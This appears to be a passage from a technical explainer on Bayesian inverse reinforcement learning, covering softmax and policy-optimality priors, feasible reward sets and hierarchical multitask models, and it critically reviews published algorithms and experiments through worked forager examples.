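Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also describe a second version, the reward-augmented model. Here a reward function gives each combination of state and action a probability distribution over rewards, such as an 80% chance of finding a berry. The demonstrator receives a reward drawn from that distribution at every step. The observer doesn't see these rewards but can infer a joint posterior over the reward function, the policy and the sequence of rewards the demonstrator collected.

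The sampler for this model alternates between simulating what the forager found and drawing new parameters. Suppose each of the forager's paths holds a berry with some unknown chance, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over each chance. The sampler first simulates the finds, say six berries on the seven left visits and one on the three right visits. Given these finds, the posterior for each chance is a Beta distribution found by counting: Beta(7, 2) for the left path, with a mean of 0.78, and Beta(2, 3) for the right path, with a mean of 0.40. The sampler draws a new pair of chances from these distributions and a new η from the Gamma prior, and accepts or rejects them according to how well they explain the seven lefts and three rights. It then simulates new finds from the current pair of chances and repeats the process.

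Sampling the demonstrator's finds is useful if those finds are the object of study, but it adds no evidence about the reward function. The modelled demonstrator already knows its chances of finding a berry, so whether it finds one does not change what it does next. Both models therefore give the same posterior over reward functions and η, and any difference between their results must come from the sampling. A likely cause is that the second sampler draws each new reward function using finds simulated under the previous one, which keeps successive samples close together.

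### Drawing samples from the posterior

For the basic model, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general form of the Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling described earlier. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a candidate reward function from P(ρ).
2. Draw a candidate η from the Gamma prior.
3. Compute the optimal Q-values for the candidate reward, and from them the softmax policy.
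4. Compute L, the probability that this policy gives to the observed actions.
5. Move to the candidate with probability min(1, L for the candidate / L for the current reward and η). Otherwise, stay and count the current pair again.

The acceptance ratio here compares only likelihoods, whereas in the simpler sampler, which proposes small random changes, it compares prior times likelihood. In general, the ratio compares each point's posterior density divided by the density with which the sampler proposes it. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood L, and the proposals here come from the prior, so the prior cancels and leaves L. The prior still affects the samples because rewards that are more probable under it are proposed more often.

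At one point in the forager example, the program holds (0, 1) with η = 0.2, which gives the record a probability of 0.00062. It draws (1, 0) with η = 1.5 and moves there because the record's probability rises to 0.00148. It next draws (1, 0) with η = 3, which lowers the probability to 0.00008 because such a skilled forager should rarely go right. The ratio of the new probability to the current one is 0.05, so the program has a 5% chance of moving. It most likely stays and counts the current pair again. In the long run, it spends 85% of its rounds on (1, 0).

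The algorithm printed in the 2011 paper, however, divides each likelihood by the prior densities of the reward and η before comparing candidates, a step the paper's derivation does not support. Because the sampler already proposes candidates from the prior, this division removes the prior from the result. The chain then behaves as if all rewards and all positive values of η were equally plausible beforehand.

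For the forager this raises the posterior probability of (1, 0) from 0.85 to 0.91. The effect is worse for a demonstrator whose every action is the best one under a single candidate reward. The record's probability under that reward approaches 1 as η grows, and without the prior nothing stops η from drifting upwards indefinitely. In the experiments the reward prior was uniform, so dividing by it made no difference, but the Gamma prior on η was not uniform. The paper describes the experiments as running the printed procedure, but it is unclear whether the code contained the same slip. In their follow-up paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw candidates from the prior and weight them by likelihood alone, as the derivation implies.

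Drawing candidates from the prior is simple, but it wastes computation when the record is long, because most random rewards then fit it badly and the program rejects them. Later samplers were designed to avoid both this waste and the forward planning.

### How the observer can do better than the demonstrator

Once the observer has the posterior, it can plan for itself. Its best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, which is the average of the candidate rewards weighted by posterior probability. For the forager, this mean is 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right, so the observer should always go left, for an expected reward of 0.85 per visit. Copying the forager by going left 70% of the time would give an expected reward of only 0.64.

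The improvement comes from separating the demonstrator's reward from the noise in its choices, then leaving out the noise. Having more states helps further, because Bellman's equation links the choices in one state to the rewards in others. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese at three junctions and turns the wrong way at a fourth. A reward at the cheese explains the first three turns, and a softmax policy can account for the fourth as a mistake. Planning for that reward then gives the correct turn at the fourth junction, although the mouse never made it.

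Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can't outperform the demonstrator, because it copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani similarly prove that, under the maximum-entropy approach, an observer who treats several demonstrators of different quality as one expert learns a policy that earns exactly their average reward.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees an improvement. They assume that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The learner is sure to beat the demonstrations if

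(best possible value − average value of the demonstrations) > policy gap + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

The policy gap is the largest difference, over all features, between the totals that the truly optimal policy and the learner's policy collect. The largest reward error is the inferred reward's greatest error in any single state. With γ = 0.9, no policy gap and a largest error of 0.01, the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible value by more than 0.2 for the learner to be sure of beating it. With γ = 0.99, it must fall short by more than 2, because small errors add up over a longer future. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, provided that the learner can still recover its reward.

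The proviso matters because planning exaggerates the observer's conclusions, including mistaken ones. If the forager really wants the food on the right, an observer who always goes left gets no reward, while the forager went right on three visits in ten.

### Experiments on random problems and mazes

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on simulated random decision problems and mazes. The random decision problems had four actions, each leading to a different, possibly overlapping, quarter of the states. The mazes were grids with walls placed at random over about a quarter of the area. The demonstrator moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise ended up in a random neighbouring square. Every state and action had its own chance of giving a reward, drawn at random for each task.

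The demonstrator followed a softmax policy and supplied one trajectory. Both samplers used the Gamma(1, 1) prior for η and a uniform prior for rewards. They drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 2,000, which still reflected the starting point. The experimenters then computed the optimal policy for each method's estimated reward and scored it by its loss under the true reward, which is the gap between its value and the best possible value, summed over all states. They averaged the loss over 100 randomly generated tasks and gave every method the same demonstrations.

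They compared the samplers with three older methods:

- Ng and Russell's linear program, which needs a policy as its input. The experimenters estimated one from the trajectory, and in the mazes they smoothed the estimate so that rarely visited states did not upset it.
- PolicyWalk, the sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, which they started from the linear program's answer because other starting points generally did worse.
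- MWAL, the algorithm that Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, designed to let a learner surpass its teacher.

The basic sampler always had a lower loss than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The reward-augmented sampler had a loss between the two and did not reliably beat the demonstrator. On average, the older methods did no better than the demonstrator, and they were often much worse. Longer trajectories helped the two new samplers considerably and the older methods less. The ranking of the methods did not depend on the number of states.

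Reviewers of the paper pointed out that summing the loss over all states might favour some methods. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that, on closer inspection, the basic sampler's policies were strictly better than the others, so weighting the states differently would not change the result.

The comparison was less fair to MWAL than it appears. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the feature weights that make that policy do worst relative to the demonstrator. The weights can't be negative, so the learner knows in advance which features are good. A policy that collects more of every feature than the demonstrator does is therefore better whatever the true weights are.

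In the 2011 tests, the features were the discounted numbers of visits to each state. These add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so no policy can visit every state more often than the demonstrator, and the learner's safest choice is to match the demonstrator's visits exactly. MWAL tracked the demonstrator's performance closely. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis write that it could technically have done better and suggest that worst-case reasoning made it too cautious. With these features, however, no policy was guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator.

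The larger objection is that the demonstrators were softmax agents with a single η, acting on exact optimal Q-values, just as the new samplers assume. The linear program assumes a perfect demonstrator, and PolicyWalk uses a fixed η without the normalising term that a softmax policy needs. The tests show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but they give little evidence about whether it would work for people or animals.

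The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of inferring η, because the new samplers differ from PolicyWalk in three ways. They normalise the likelihood, infer η and use a different prior on rewards. A softmax model with the normaliser and a fixed η would have been the natural comparison, but the experiments did not include one.

A little evidence comes from human behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled human players of two Atari games with games played by a trained program, and estimated a separate η and reward distortion for each source. On the combined data, their method scored 17% higher than a standard algorithm that treats all demonstrations alike, but on the program's games alone the two did about equally well. The gain may be due less to the players' skill than to the recordings, which came from screenshots of web browsers and had different colours and timing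 from the simulator. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis chose softmax for convenience, and their lemma holds for any P(π | ρ). They mention in a footnote that the observer could put a prior on how close to optimal the policy is, without assuming a formula for how the demonstrator errs. Later the same year, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf called a parametric form such as softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify".

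## A prior on how close to optimal the agent is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not spell out their objection to softmax, but one plausible objection is that it commits the observer to a detailed theory of error. Under softmax, the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their optimal Q-values, and in the same way in every state. Observers rarely have evidence for such a theory before they see any behaviour. A prior on η is also hard to choose, because few people know what η = 2 would look like. An observer is more likely to know roughly how much the demonstrator tends to lose by acting suboptimally. For example, a dispatcher might know that taxi drivers seldom waste more than five minutes on a trip, without knowing how they choose their turns.

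### Policy first, reward second

The softmax model draws a reward and then a policy that serves it. The second model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf reverses the order. It draws a policy from a prior P(π) that ignores rewards, then a tolerance ε from a prior P(ε), and finally a reward under which the policy is ε-optimal. This means that in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) < ε

where V\* is the best possible value under that reward and V^π is the value of the policy. The observer lists candidate rewards and gives each a weight w(ρ). For a given policy and tolerance, the model shares out the probability among the rewards that pass the test:

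P(ρ | ε, π) = w(ρ) / (total weight of all rewards that pass), or 0 if ρ fails

The recorded actions depend only on the policy, so the observer can work in two stages. The first stage computes P(π | D), the posterior over policies, and involves no rewards at all. For the forager, if every probability of going left is equally likely beforehand, seven lefts and three rights give a Beta(8, 4) distribution with a mean of 0.67. The second stage turns beliefs about policies into beliefs about rewards:

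P(ρ | D) = the average, over policies drawn from P(π | D), of ∫ P(ρ | ε, π) P(ε) dε

The integral over ε reduces to a short sum. The program samples K policies from the posterior and computes each policy's loss, meaning its largest shortfall in any state, under each candidate reward. For a given policy, the set of passing rewards changes only when ε crosses one of that policy's losses. Between two neighbouring losses, P(ρ | ε, π) is constant, so the program multiplies it by the prior probability that ε lies between them and adds up the results. With an exponential prior of rate c, the probability that ε lies between a and b is e^(−ca) − e^(−cb).

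Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error that comes from using K sampled policies in place of the whole posterior. If there are finitely many candidate rewards, all between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.70, on values that range up to 20. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 580,000 samples. The proof has a small gap, because the theorem concerns the worst state but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one state at a time. That inequality limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its expectation. Covering all the states at once adds a term that grows slowly with their number, and for five states it raises the bound from 0.70 to about 0.75. The theorem covers only sampling error, so a small bound does not mean that the posterior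 favours the true reward.

### The forager again

Suppose the observer has settled on a policy that goes left 70% of the time. The observer considers only the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights. The policy loses 0.3 per visit under the first reward and 0.7 under the second. Let the prior on ε be exponential with rate 5, so its mean is 0.2.

| Tolerance ε | Prior probability | Rewards that pass |
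|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 0.777 | None |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.193 | (1, 0) |
| Above 0.7 | 0.030 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The reward (1, 0) gets all of the middle row and half of the last, or 0.208. The reward (0, 1) gets 0.015. Rescaling these so that they sum to 1 gives 0.93 and 0.07.

In the first row, the formula divides zero by zero because no candidate passes when ε is below 0.3. Rescaling amounts to assuming that ε is above 0.3, which throws away 78% of the prior. The observer expected a forager that loses little, but a 70% policy loses more than that under either candidate reward, so it might be sensible to doubt the list of candidates.

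Adding the flat reward (0.5, 0.5) removes the gap, because every policy is optimal for it and it therefore passes at any tolerance above zero. But the flat reward then gets all of the first row's probability, half of the second's and a third of the last's, for a total of 0.88. The observer therefore concludes that the forager probably doesn't care which path it takes.

| Candidate rewards, equally weighted | Prefers left | Indifferent | Prefers right |
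|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.93 | – | 0.07 |
| The same two and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| The same three and (1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| All non-negative pairs that sum to 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |

The behaviour and the prior on ε are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the list of candidates. The last row is closest to Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's experiments, where rewards sum to 1 and vary continuously. Exactly flat rewards then have zero probability, but nearly flat ones, including some that slightly favour the right path, still pass at small tolerances.

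Equal weights can favour some rewards over others. With three candidates and a uniform prior over policies, the flat reward has a prior probability of 0.81 because it passes the test for every policy. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe the weights as an unnormalised prior on rewards, but the model's actual prior also depends on how many policies each reward passes the test for. To give the three rewards equal prior probabilities, an observer would have to give the flat one a much smaller weight.

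The tolerance is also only an upper limit, so rewards under which the forager makes no mistakes always remain in the set. A flat reward, for example, passes at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.5. An observer who is sure that the forager makes serious mistakes therefore can't express this by moving the prior on ε upwards.

### What more data can do

With a longer record, the observer knows the policy better, but P(ρ | π), the probability of each reward given the policy, does not change. With the two candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1), averaging over the Beta(8, 4) posterior gives (1, 0) a probability of about 0.82, close to the 0.85 from the softmax model with a Gamma prior on η. If the forager keeps going left 70% of the time, the probability levels off at 0.93 however many visits the observer records, but the softmax model reaches odds of about 20,000 to 1 after 100 visits.

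The cap helps with the forager that wants the right path but misremembers where it leads, because the true reward, (0, 1), keeps a probability of 0.07 indefinitely. A prior with a rate of 1 instead of 5 allows for much larger losses and raises that probability to about a third.

Separating the policy from the reward works less well in larger problems. In a state the demonstrator never visited, the posterior over policies is the same as the prior, so a uniform prior implies random behaviour there. Because the loss is the largest shortfall in any state, a demonstrator that acted optimally in every state it visited can still appear to lose a lot under its true reward. The inference therefore favours rewards under which the unvisited states hardly matter. The softmax model avoids this problem because a reward inferred from the visited states also predicts behaviour in the unvisited ones.

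### Experiments on a chain

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared their two models on the Chain task, a standard test problem with five states in a row, using γ = 0.95. In the experiment where they varied the amount of data, the first state had a reward of 0.2, the last had a reward of 1 and the others had none, so an agent had to pass up a small reward to reach a larger one. They built both models for several tasks at once, with a hyperprior over the tasks, but used a single task in this comparison.

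They ran the softmax model with likelihood-weighted draws from the prior, but for the policy-optimality model they drew policies directly from P(π | D). They also included the older MWAL algorithm and an imitator that copies the demonstrator. The demonstrations were long enough for the imitator to do fairly well. The policy-optimality model was consistently better than the imitator, while the softmax model converged slowly. With more data, the policy-optimality model became much more efficient than the softmax model, though it took a constant factor longer per sample because of the extra sum over tolerances.

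The result probably reflects the sampling method more than the assumptions about the demonstrator. When the record is long, most rewards drawn from the prior fit it poorly, while policies drawn from P(π | D) always fit it. In another test on the same task, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler did slightly better than weighted draws for the softmax model, but the comparison on longer records used only weighted draws. The paper's experiment on random decision problems tested only the softmax model, so the evidence for the policy-optimality prior comes from one five-state problem.

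### Keeping every reward that fits

Other researchers bound the demonstrator's shortfall without using probabilities. The observer assumes a maximum shortfall and keeps every reward consistent with it, and these rewards form the feasible reward set. For the forager's 70% policy, a bound of 0.5 excludes (0, 1) and keeps the other three of the four original candidates. A bound of 0.2 keeps only the two flat rewards, so if the true reward is (1, 0), the observer has permanently ruled it out. The Bayesian model would only make (1, 0) less probable, as long as the prior on ε puts some weight on larger values.

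*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, with known bounds on how far the weaker ones are from optimal. The optimal demonstrator shows which action is best, and the weaker ones limit how much worse the alternatives can be.

With γ = 0.9, the first mouse's choice to walk past a crumb worth 1 implied that the cheese was worth at least 1.23, but gave no upper limit. Suppose a second mouse eats the crumb, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.5 by doing so. Then 0.81 times the value of the cheese is at most 1.5, so the cheese is worth at most 1.85.

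If the weaker demonstrator takes an action with probability p in a state where the optimal one never takes it, that action's Q-value is at most ε / (N × p) below the best action's. Here N is the discounted number of visits the weaker demonstrator makes to that state, counted from whichever starting point gives the tightest bound. A weaker demonstrator is most useful when they act differently from the optimal one but lose little value, and they add no information if they behave identically.

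The bounds are hard to get without knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues derive some that hold for any reward between 0 and 1. For instance, if a demonstrator is optimal except that it uses a discount factor γ′ in place of γ, its loss is at most 2 × abs(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, it is 10, the largest value any policy can have, so it rules nothing out.

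Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the feasible set requires at least as many samples with weaker demonstrators as with the optimal demonstrator alone, and can require many more if a weaker one takes some of its actions only rarely. In a test on a forest-management problem with ten states and γ = 0.9, the weaker demonstrators cut the largest possible Q-value gap well below its usual limit of 10 for many actions. However, the researchers computed these bounds from the true reward, which a real observer would not have.

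### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do without an optimal demonstrator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They declare a bound on each imperfect demonstrator's loss and keep only the rewards consistent with every bound. They measure loss from the starting states instead of in every state, and require each reward function to be non-negative and sum to 1. The constraints are linear, so a linear program can search the remaining rewards.

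Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator loses more than its bound allows under at least one reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give two guarantees that assume the bounds are true. The first applies when some mixture of demonstrators is almost optimal. Under any reward left in the set, the truly optimal policy then loses at most the mixture's average bound plus the total difference between how often the mixture and the optimal policy take each action in each state.

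The second guarantee requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly tight bound and would break it if that reward were true. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but having somebody demonstrate each skill isn't enough. Suppose a route has two forks with food worth 1 on the left at each. One forager goes left only at the first fork, and another goes left only at the second, so each loses 1. Each would also lose 1 if the food were on the right at both forks. The bounds therefore don't rule out this wrong reward, even though between them the foragers have shown the correct turn at each fork.

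Kim and colleagues prove that fitting a maximum causal entropy model can fail where their method works. In a version of their example, one forager goes left on 90% of visits and has a declared suboptimality bound of 0.1, while ten others always go right and have a bound of 1. A bound of 1 excludes no rewards, so only the first forager constrains the feasible set, and any reward in that set favours the right path by at most 0.11. A softmax model with η = 1 for everyone fits the majority and infers that the right path is much better. Giving each forager its own η wouldn't help, because the ten make the same mistake every time. The feasible set does better because the observer's bounds identify which forager is close to optimal.

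They tested this on 20 random grid worlds of 400 squares, each with 20 portals. Every simulated demonstrator knew how to use some portals and ignored the rest. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, where lower is better.

| What the demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
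| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal, all different | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The improvement in the last two rows is more impressive, because no demonstrator there knows more than one portal. But a flat reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, since every policy is optimal for it. Kim and colleagues avoid flat rewards by choosing the reward in the feasible set that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy, so the results in the table depend on that rule as well as on the bounds. Their maximum entropy baseline also used η = 1 for every demonstrator, while Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate a separate value for each, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that infer skill.

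A second experiment avoids the flat-reward problem. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools, such as one for adding and one for dividing. Each simulated demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues then measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one, which would be 50% for a flat reward. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. With the maximum entropy method, it averaged 32%.

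In practice the observer may not know the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. The bounds are then settings to tune, like η in a softmax model.

### Lower bounds and degrees of fit

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, let the observer set both a lower and an upper limit on the loss. For the 70% forager, limits of 0.1 and 0.5 leave only (1, 0) out of the four candidates. They exclude the flat rewards, under which the forager would lose nothing, and (0, 1), under which it would lose 0.7. The lower limit lets an observer who knows that the demonstrator makes mistakes use that knowledge, which the tolerance in the Bayesian model does not allow.

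They also replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the loss falls outside the declared range. Suppose an observer assumes a person is optimal, and the person picks a muffin over a cake. Rewards of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake fail the strict test, and so do rewards of 0 and 1. The first pair misses by 0.01 and the second by 1, so the first describes the person's tastes much better.

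Grading rewards this way also makes them easier to learn about. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to recover the feasible set accurately must, in the worst case, sample the demonstrator's action at least as many times as there are states. This holds even if the rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, because one surprising action in an unseen state can change the whole set. The graded measure depends only on the demonstrator's average performance, which one rarely visited state barely affects.

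## Hierarchical models for many tasks and many demonstrators

An observer often has records from several demonstrators, or from one demonstrator at several tasks. In a hierarchical model, each demonstrator has its own reward and policy, drawn from a distribution that all the demonstrators share. The observer infers that distribution from all the records together. This uses what the records have in common, which analysing each one alone would miss, and keeps the differences that would be lost by treating them all as the work of one demonstrator.

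### How one record informs another

In the models so far, the observer chose P(ρ) and P(π | ρ) before seeing any behaviour. A hierarchical model treats this pair of priors, which we can call φ, as another unknown. The observer holds a hyperprior P(φ), a probability distribution over possible priors. The model draws φ from the hyperprior, and then draws a reward ρₘ, a policy πₘ and a trajectory dₘ for each demonstrator m. Bayes' theorem gives

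P(φ, all ρₘ, all πₘ | all dₘ) ∝ P(φ) × the product over m of [P(dₘ | πₘ) × P(πₘ | ρₘ, φ) × P(ρₘ | φ)]

If the observer knew φ, the product would split into a separate posterior for each demonstrator, and learning about one would not affect the others. Because φ is unknown, each record changes the observer's beliefs about φ, and so changes the prior for the other demonstrators.

Suppose the observer watches five foragers at the same fork. Four of them each visit ten times and go left on seven of those visits. The fifth visits once and goes right. Every forager has either the reward (1, 0) or the reward (0, 1) and follows a softmax policy with η = 1, so it takes its preferred path 73% of the time. If the observer considers the fifth forager alone and gives the two rewards equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability that it prefers left is 0.27.

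Now suppose the observer thinks that the share of foragers preferring left is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal odds. A left-preferring forager is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as a right-preferring one to produce seven lefts in ten. Each of the four long records is therefore 7.7 times as probable if the share is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, and together they make 0.9 about 3,600 times as probable as 0.1. Before the fifth forager is observed, its chance of preferring left is therefore 0.90. It then turns right, which has probability 0.27 if it prefers left and 0.73 if it prefers right. Weighting these by 0.90 and 0.10 gives 0.242 and 0.073, so the chance that it prefers left is now 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.073) = 0.77.

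The result depends on how alike the observer expects the foragers to be.

| Share of foragers that prefer left, as the observer sees it beforehand | Chance that the fifth prefers left |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.64 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.77 |
| 1 or 0, equally likely | More than 0.9999 |

The top row is the same as analysing each forager alone. In the bottom row, the observer assumes all five foragers want the same thing, so it attributes the right turn to chance.

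Pooling helps when individual records are short and the population is fairly uniform. If 90 of 100 foragers prefer left and each makes one turn, an observer who judges each forager by that turn gets about 73 right. An observer who has learned from earlier foragers that 90% prefer left judges that all 100 do, and gets 90 right. But that observer is wrong about all ten foragers that prefer right, while the first observer gets about seven of those ten right.

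A longer record makes pooling less likely to misjudge an unusual individual. If the share of foragers preferring left is 0.9, a forager must turn right three times in a row before the observer considers a preference for right more likely than not. Pooling causes more lasting errors if the fifth forager comes from a different population, such as another species, because the others' records are then irrelevant to it and the model cannot represent this.

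### The multitask model

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf introduced a hierarchical model for inverse reinforcement learning in 2011. Its data can come from one demonstrator performing several tasks, or from several demonstrators who perform the same task with different preferences. The version they test on several tasks extends the softmax model.

In one hierarchical model, a reward function is a total reward of 1 spread over the states. Its prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The prior has a positive parameter for each state, and the average reward of a state is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. If the parameters are well below 1, each draw puts most of the reward in a few states. If they are large, draws stay close to the average. Tasks that share these parameters therefore share a tendency to reward certain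 states.

Each demonstrator also has its own η, drawn from a Gamma distribution whose two parameters come from the hyperprior. An observer who has seen several skilled demonstrators will then expect the next one to be skilled.

Fixing the total reward leaves some ambiguity between the reward and η, although Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf write that it clearly separates them. A forager with reward (1, 0) and η = 1 behaves exactly like one with reward (0.75, 0.25) and η = 2, and both rewards sum to 1, so only the priors can distinguish the two.

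The simplest way to compute the posterior is to draw from the prior and weight each draw by how well it fits:

1. Draw a pair of priors φ from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward and an η from φ, and compute the softmax policy.
3. Compute the probability of each task's record under its policy, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Repeat K times, then divide each product by the sum of all K products to get the weights.
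5. Estimate each task's reward as the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it.

Each draw has one weight for all the tasks, so it gets a high weight only if it fits every task. If one draw in ten fits a given task reasonably well, only about one in 10²⁰ fits twenty tasks. A better estimate would draw many rewards for each task under the same φ, average the probabilities within each task, and then multiply the averages, because the tasks are independent once φ is fixed. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also give a Metropolis-Hastings version.

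They first compared the weighted-draw method with an imitator on chain problems with random rewards, dividing ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The multitask model's advantage grew with the number of tasks, as one would expect, since the imitator had fewer demonstrations of each task to copy.

The larger experiment used random decision problems. For each run, the experimenters drew Dirichlet parameters from a Gamma(1, 10) distribution, then drew each task's reward function from the resulting Dirichlet. Each task had one 50-step demonstration by a softmax demonstrator. One test used 20 tasks and varied the true η from 2 to 8, and another fixed η at 8 and varied the number of tasks. The experimenters compared the multitask model with the single-task sampler, which assumes all the demonstrations share one reward, and with the older methods from the single-task experiments.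 They averaged the results over 100 runs.

With 20 tasks, the shared-reward sampler still produced better policies than the demonstrator's, and the multitask model's policies were clearly better than both. The multitask model's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the shared-reward sampler slowly got worse. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf conclude that the multitask model estimated the distribution of tasks well.

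The experiment shows that assuming a shared reward does harm when tasks differ, but it omits the other extreme, analysing each task separately with a fixed prior, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the hyperprior itself. It is also unclear how much the tasks differed. If the 10 in Gamma(1, 10) is a rate, the Dirichlet parameters average 0.1 and tasks in the same run reward quite different states. If it is a scale, the parameters average 10 and the tasks are nearly alike. The simulated demonstrators also came from the same family of distributions that the model assumes.

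### Grouping demonstrators by goal

A single shared distribution can describe a population badly if its members fall into distinct types. If some drivers like speeding in the left lane and others like driving slowly in the right, the average of their preferences describes neither group well. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that the multitask model shares a prior but does not group trajectories with similar rewards.

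Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed a method that does group them, also in 2011. The observer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with a guess at each group's reward. It then alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group and refitting each group's reward with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities. For two equally large groups of foragers with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), a forager that goes left in seven of ten choices belongs to the left-preferring group with probability 0.98. This procedure, called expectation-maximisation, never makes the fit worse, but it can settle on a poor grouping that no small change improves.

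In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim removed the need to choose the number of groups by using a Dirichlet process mixture, which sets no upper limit on that number. When M trajectories already have groups, the next one joins an existing group of size n with probability n / (α + M) and starts a new group with probability α / (α + M). Each new group's reward is drawn from an ordinary reward prior. The concentration α controls how readily new groups form. With α = 1, the expected number of groups is about three for 12 trajectories and about five for 100.

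Suppose α = 1 and the observer is sure that the first four foragers form one left-preferring group. The fifth joins them with probability 4/5. Otherwise it draws a new reward, which favours left half the time. Its prior chance of preferring left is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which falls to 0.77 after one right turn, as in the earlier example. Unlike in that example, the model now also assigns a probability to the fifth forager being the first of a new type.

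To sample from the posterior, Choi and Kim alternate two steps. For each trajectory, the program proposes a group using the probabilities above and compares how well the old and new groups' rewards explain the trajectory. It then moves each group's reward slightly in the direction that increases its posterior probability, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result. This takes less computation than expectation-maximisation, which solves several complete inverse reinforcement learning problems in every round.

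They tested the model on a simulated motorway with three drivers. One likes to go fast in the left lane, another in the right lane, and both avoid collisions. The third drives slowly and tries to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps, without labels. The loss in the table is the value lost by planning for the inferred reward instead of the true one, averaged over ten data sets.

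| Method | Average loss | Number of groups found | Loss on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian analysis of each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Expectation-maximisation, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Expectation-maximisation, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

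Expectation-maximisation did worst when its maximum number of groups was set correctly, because it often got stuck with only two groups, combining drivers with opposite tastes. The resulting loss was almost nine times that from ignoring the groups. The Dirichlet process found slightly too many groups on average, but this does little harm because splitting a group only leaves fewer trajectories for each part.

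In another test, four players of a Mario game supplied three trajectories each. One player was an expert, one collected coins and avoided killing enemies, one killed enemies and avoided coins, and one rushed to the end. The Dirichlet process sorted the trajectories into five groups. Choi and Kim count one mistake, a coin collector's trajectory that was grouped with the expert's. The model also put one of the enemy killer's trajectories in a group of its own, although its inferred reward was similar to that of the other two. Expectation-maximisation mixed up more of the players' trajectories, even after 100 restarts.

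Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combine this kind of grouping with the maximum-entropy model of whole trajectories. They observed workers sorting onions on a farm's processing line and saw two common techniques. Workers either roll many onions at once to expose their surfaces, which is quick but inaccurate, or pick up single onions and inspect them closely. The same worker may switch between the two. Arora and colleagues solve one optimisation problem that spreads probability widely over trajectories within each group while using as few groups as possible. In a simulation with a robot demonstrator, their method learned both techniques and improved on two earlier methods, though one of the learned techniques could still be improved.

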